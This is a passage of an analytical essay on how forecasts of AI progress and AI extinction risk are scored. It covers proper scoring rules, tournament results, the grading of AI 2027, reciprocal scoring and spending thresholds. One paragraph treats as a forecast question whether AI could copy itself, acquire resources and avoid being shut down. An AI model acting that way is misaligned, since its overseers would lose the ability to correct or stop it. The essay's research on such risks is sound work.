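Before their next update, forecasters could fix the outcome, list the evidence, set the weights and promise to report any departures from these choices. Most of this needs no new data, but the counting often does need new work, such as a better study of how fast programmers at AI companies work, or a historian's tally of abandoned research projects. The best time to agree on the weights is before anyone does that work, while neither side knows which weights would favour its view.

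## Scoring forecasts and using those that cannot be scored

A forecaster who fixes every choice in advance can still be wrong. People usually judge forecasters by comparing many of their forecasts with what happened, which is possible for benchmark results but not for human extinction.

### Scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better on both.

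| Outcome | Brier score for a 10% forecast | Brier score for a 1% forecast | Log score for a 10% forecast | Log score for a 1% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.81 | 0.98 | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| It doesn't happen | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Under the Brier score, someone who believes *p* but reports *q* worsens their expected score by (*q* − *p*)². The rules differ most when a forecaster is nearly certain and wrong. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that happens gets a Brier score of 1, which good forecasts on other questions can offset. Under the log rule, their score is infinite, and no other forecasts can offset it.

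### Whether a record can reveal exaggerated small risks

Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1% and another puts it at one in a million. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't use the forecasters' track records to decide whom to believe. The first forecaster might have the better record because they are better at everyday questions, and still overestimate rare dangers by orders of magnitude.

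They support this with a thought experiment. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The first always reports the true probability. The second does the same but never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that the first forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of getting the better log score, and about a trillion to have the same chance of getting the better Brier score.

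The calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in which events happen affects their scores far more than the tiny difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, most of that luck cancels out, because their scores differ only on events with a true probability below 1%. The table repeats the calculation under other assumptions, including the constants that the original estimate leaves out.

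| Questions the two forecasters answer | Forecasts needed, log score | Forecasts needed, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, probabilities from 0% to 100% | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| The same questions, probabilities from 0% to 100% | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| The same questions, all with probabilities below 1% | 1,000 | 800 |

A simple count can be even quicker. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, the forecasts were probably too high, because accurate 1% forecasts would produce this result only about 5% of the time. Smaller probabilities need more questions, and the same check on forecasts of 0.01% takes about 30,000.

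Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong that this kind of error is undetectable in general. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) describes a well-established example, the favourite–longshot bias, in which bettors pay too much for unlikely outcomes. Records also show skill with small probabilities. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017) studied a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, and its co-author Jeffrey Friedman told the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum that using precise numbers improved accuracy most on very rare events. Statisticians are also developing tests for forecasts of extremes. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) shows that forecasts can pass the standard checks and still be unreliable about extreme outcomes.

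A harder problem is that skill in forecasting one subject may not carry over to another. *The knowability of the future* examined about a million resolved prediction-market contracts and found that events happened about as often as their prices implied. But *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* warns that pooling subjects can hide large differences between them. Even if a forecaster answered a thousand questions about rare storms, coups and bankruptcies and proved reliable on all three, a sceptic could still say that none of them resembles AI extinction. The objection about track records therefore depends on the objection that AI risk has no reference class.

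Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules encourage high estimates, because the log score heavily penalizes forecasters who rate a rare event too low. They say that someone with a wide range of estimates should rationally report the upper end. But under a proper scoring rule, the best report is the average of the range, as they acknowledge in a footnote. For someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, that is 0.505%. This is near the top of the range on a logarithmic scale, but it is also that person's overall probability of the event, so the rule hasn't inflated the estimate.

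### How the 2022 tournament's forecasts turned out

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included short-range questions so that its organisers could later check who was right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports results for the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it by more.

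| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Actual score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Actual score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

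On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the whole set would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts. That would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. But the same advances in language models were behind all four results, so they are closer to one surprise than four.

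On climate technology, the experts made larger errors than the superforecasters. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but they did not beat a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the formula that extended the trend.

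The institute found no meaningful correlation between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-range risk. This is a weak test because it covers few questions, and only some of them concerned AI. Better forecasts of benchmarks might also justify more trust in someone's timeline, but most of the gap in risk estimates comes from disagreement about what happens after AGI arrives, and benchmark scores are little help in predicting whether people would keep control of it.

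The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Other short-range records

Skilled forecasters were also too cautious about AI outside the tournament. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters hired through the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

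A group that expected rapid progress did better in 2025. Epoch AI compared the year's results with forecasts from 421 people, most of whom expected human-level AI within 15 years. Their median forecast for the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. They were further off about AI's effects on the world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, but the total was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

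Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. This can happen because people who expect the same benchmark results next year may still disagree about what those results mean. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, for example, has argued for timelines of several decades without expecting benchmark progress to be slow.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys its expert panel every month, so it will build a longer record. In April 2026 the best AI model had an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported a model at 3.1 hours. That was most of the gain the panel expected for the year, with more than seven months left. The forecast may prove too low, but nobody can score it until the year ends.

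Another of the panel's questions shows how much a score can depend on wording. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models on June 12, shortly after the survey closed. The order didn't count because the models were already public, so a forecaster who had expected governments to start blocking advanced AI in 2026 would get no credit despite being right in substance.

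AI systems may make long forecasting records easier to build. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs by 0.26 points per question, a difference easily explained by chance. A program can answer a thousand questions about rare events much faster than a person can, but somebody would still have to write the questions and wait for the outcomes.

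### Events that would change people's minds

Short-range questions would be more useful if worried and sceptical forecasters expected different answers and would change their views depending on the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for such questions in its 2023 project with both groups. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 was 0.12%, and the worried group's was 20%.

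One of the project's best questions was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said that a positive finding would make them more worried, and the worried group said that a negative one would reassure them. But even one of the strongest questions was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or one percentage point out of 20. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) therefore presents the project as a study of the limits of this kind of collaboration.

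Bayes' rule shows why one finding changes a forecast so little. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Few events before 2030 could be that decisive. For example, an AI system that can copy itself might exist in either world.

The two groups' forecasts were much closer for the distant future. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a major fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Part of the original dispute was therefore about how soon AI could do such damage and whether the damage would be an existential catastrophe.

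### Grading *AI 2027*

A detailed story about the future can also be scored, though the grader has more choices to make. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project compared events with *AI 2027* and concluded that AI was progressing at roughly 70% to 90% of the story's pace. The range reflects different choices about which measures to include and how to combine them.

Suppose five measures have moved at 100%, 90%, 80%, 75% and 0% of the predicted pace. Their average is 69% and their median is 80%. Dropping the last measure raises the average to 86%. The forecasters faced the same kinds of choice. They removed older predictions about benchmarks and computing power from the evaluation, and they left out the leading Chinese company's computing budget because they had too little data.

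They also changed a baseline after publication, lowering their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research when the story began. This made progress on that measure look much slower than on the others. Their worst prediction was about public attention to AI, measured by a survey that showed no progress. They wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. They may be right about the survey, but forecasters are more likely to question a measure that makes them look wrong than one that makes them look right. A fair grader would therefore examine both equally closely.

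Some predictions don't fit a measure of pace. In the story, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and as far as the forecasters could tell, this had not happened. A prediction like that is better graded as wrong than as running at some percentage of the expected speed.

The choice of measures moves the forecast date by around half a year, much less than the choice of growth curve did in the original forecast. The AI Futures Project calculated that Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the story's pace, and Daniel Kokotajlo put the date in early 2028 at 60% of that pace. Those dates imply that the story reaches the milestone about 20 months after its publication in April 2025. On that basis, 90% gives February 2027 and 70% gives about September 2027.

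The forecasters published the estimates behind the grade, so a critic can restore the missing predictions and recalculate. The next evaluation would be more convincing if someone without a stake in the story set the measures and weights in advance.

### Reciprocal scoring

For questions that won't resolve in time, organisers can pay forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) says that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback comes slowly and good short-term proxies are hard to find. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offered prizes for accuracy on its questions about 2024 and 2030, and used reciprocal scoring for later dates.

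The method assumes that forecasters can get closer to the truth by working harder, and that they have no better way to predict what other people will say. If both hold, a forecaster's best strategy is to work out the right answer and assume that other careful people will find it too. When researchers used the method to forecast the effects of Covid-19 policies, the forecasts were as good as those from ordinary scoring.

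Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that either assumption holds for AI risk. If little evidence exists, extra effort doesn't bring anyone closer to the truth. Forecasters can also predict one another easily now that the tournament's medians are public. Suppose a forecaster privately believes the risk is 10% but expects the others to answer 3%, the experts' published median. The prize goes to whoever is closest to the others, so the forecaster does best by writing 3%. If everyone reasons this way, their estimates will converge on the published median, whatever it is, even if nobody has learned anything about AI.

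Organisers can reduce the problem by asking separately for each person's own belief and their prediction of the group's, and by withholding earlier results from participants, but neither step creates the missing evidence. The expert panel's AGI forecast has a related weakness, because the panellists resolve that question by vote. Someone who predicts AGI in 2050 is therefore partly predicting when colleagues will be willing to call a system AGI.

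### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose basing policy on probabilities of AI extinction because a state must be able to justify the restrictions it imposes. They don't object to such forecasts as academic work or as advice to companies, and they support forecasting AI milestones, where a forecaster can build a relevant track record. They think governments should choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

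Narayanan and Kapoor also place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, so they examine why estimates might be too high much more closely than why they might be too low. This is defensible for a law that bans something but less convincing as a general rule, because the people an uncontrolled AI would harm are also owed a justification. A reader of the essay pointed out that uncertain estimates could be too low as well as too high, and asked why policies should have to work if the risk is negligible but not if it is high. The reader also noted that Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI to increase existential risk, which is itself a judgement about probabilities.

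A government that waits for better evidence is still making such a judgement, because it is acting as if the risk were too low, or the available policies too ineffective, to justify their cost. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as before, because the experts also consider it credible that nothing will happen. Ord adds that uncertainty about when AI will transform the world will probably last until it is too late to prepare carefully.

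Another reader of the essay raised a problem for both sides. A policymaker needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, and a single p(doom) figure doesn't measure that. The figure already includes the forecaster's guess about how people will respond. Someone might give a low estimate because they expect governments to act, and it would be a mistake to use that estimate as a reason for governments not to act.

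### A threshold for spending on safety

A decision often depends only on whether the risk is above some threshold. Growiec and Prettner ask how much a planner acting for humanity would pay to lower the risk of extinction, and find that even a small risk justifies large investments in safety.

Suppose that a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in a year, and that the average person has 40 years left. If we count only people alive today, the average person would lose the equivalent of 240 years of consumption in an extinction. A safety programme that costs 1% of one year's consumption is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.01/240, or about 0.004 percentage points.

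| Estimated risk of extinction from AI | Share of the risk the programme must remove |
|---|---|
| 12% (upper quartile of the tournament's AI experts) | 0.03% |
| 3% (their median) | 0.14% |
| 0.38% (superforecasters' median) | 1.1% |
| 0.0009% (reference class of mass-casualty accidents) | More than all of it |

If the programme would remove 2% of the risk, the median expert and the median superforecaster should both support it, even though their estimates differ by a factor of eight. A government could explain its decision without saying which of them is right. It would still have to defend the 2% figure, which may be as hard to estimate as the risk itself.

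The separate decision of whether to build the technology at all has a much higher threshold, which depends on how we assume the value of life rises with consumption. Suppose AI would either cause extinction or permanently raise everyone's consumption. Let *c* be consumption relative to today's, and assume that a year of life is worth 7 − 1/*c*, which equals 6 today and can never exceed 7. Even unlimited wealth then justifies an extinction risk of at most 1/7, or 14%. If a year of life is instead worth 6 + ln *c*, its value can grow without limit. A hundredfold rise in consumption then justifies a risk of 43%, and a large enough rise justifies almost any risk.

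Growiec and Prettner find a similar split in their full model. With what they consider a realistic aversion to risk, the planner may prefer to do without AI that can replace all human labour if the danger can't be eliminated. The planner accepts that danger only when the benefits of wealth have no upper limit. Thresholds can therefore make a decision less sensitive to disputed probabilities, but an analyst can also shop for the threshold that gives a preferred answer.

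### Reporting a range

Forecasters can also publish a range instead of a single number. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave it only a 27% chance of arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord argues that a policymaker who heard only "four years" would badly misunderstand this forecast, and would plan better after hearing that such AI could be next year or six presidential terms away.

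That range is still a single probability distribution, with a definite chance for every year. Some philosophers and statisticians also allow imprecise probabilities, which represent a person's belief with a set of probabilities. Someone might say that the evidence supports any extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% and gives no reason to prefer one of those values. Under a common rule, one option is clearly better than another only if it does better for every probability in the set.

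Under this rule, the safety programme is clearly worthwhile if it would remove a tenth of the risk, because the reduction would be between 0.01 and 1 percentage points, always above the threshold of 0.004. If the programme would remove only a hundredth, the reduction would be between 0.001 and 0.1 points. That range includes the threshold, so the rule cannot settle whether the programme is worthwhile. A cautious government might then plan for the worst case and pay for the programme, while another could reasonably decline.

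Imprecise probabilities let people admit how little they know, but somebody still has to choose the ends of the range. If the lower end moves from 0.1% to 0.01%, a programme that removes a tenth of the risk might reduce it by only 0.001 percentage points, and is no longer clearly worthwhile.
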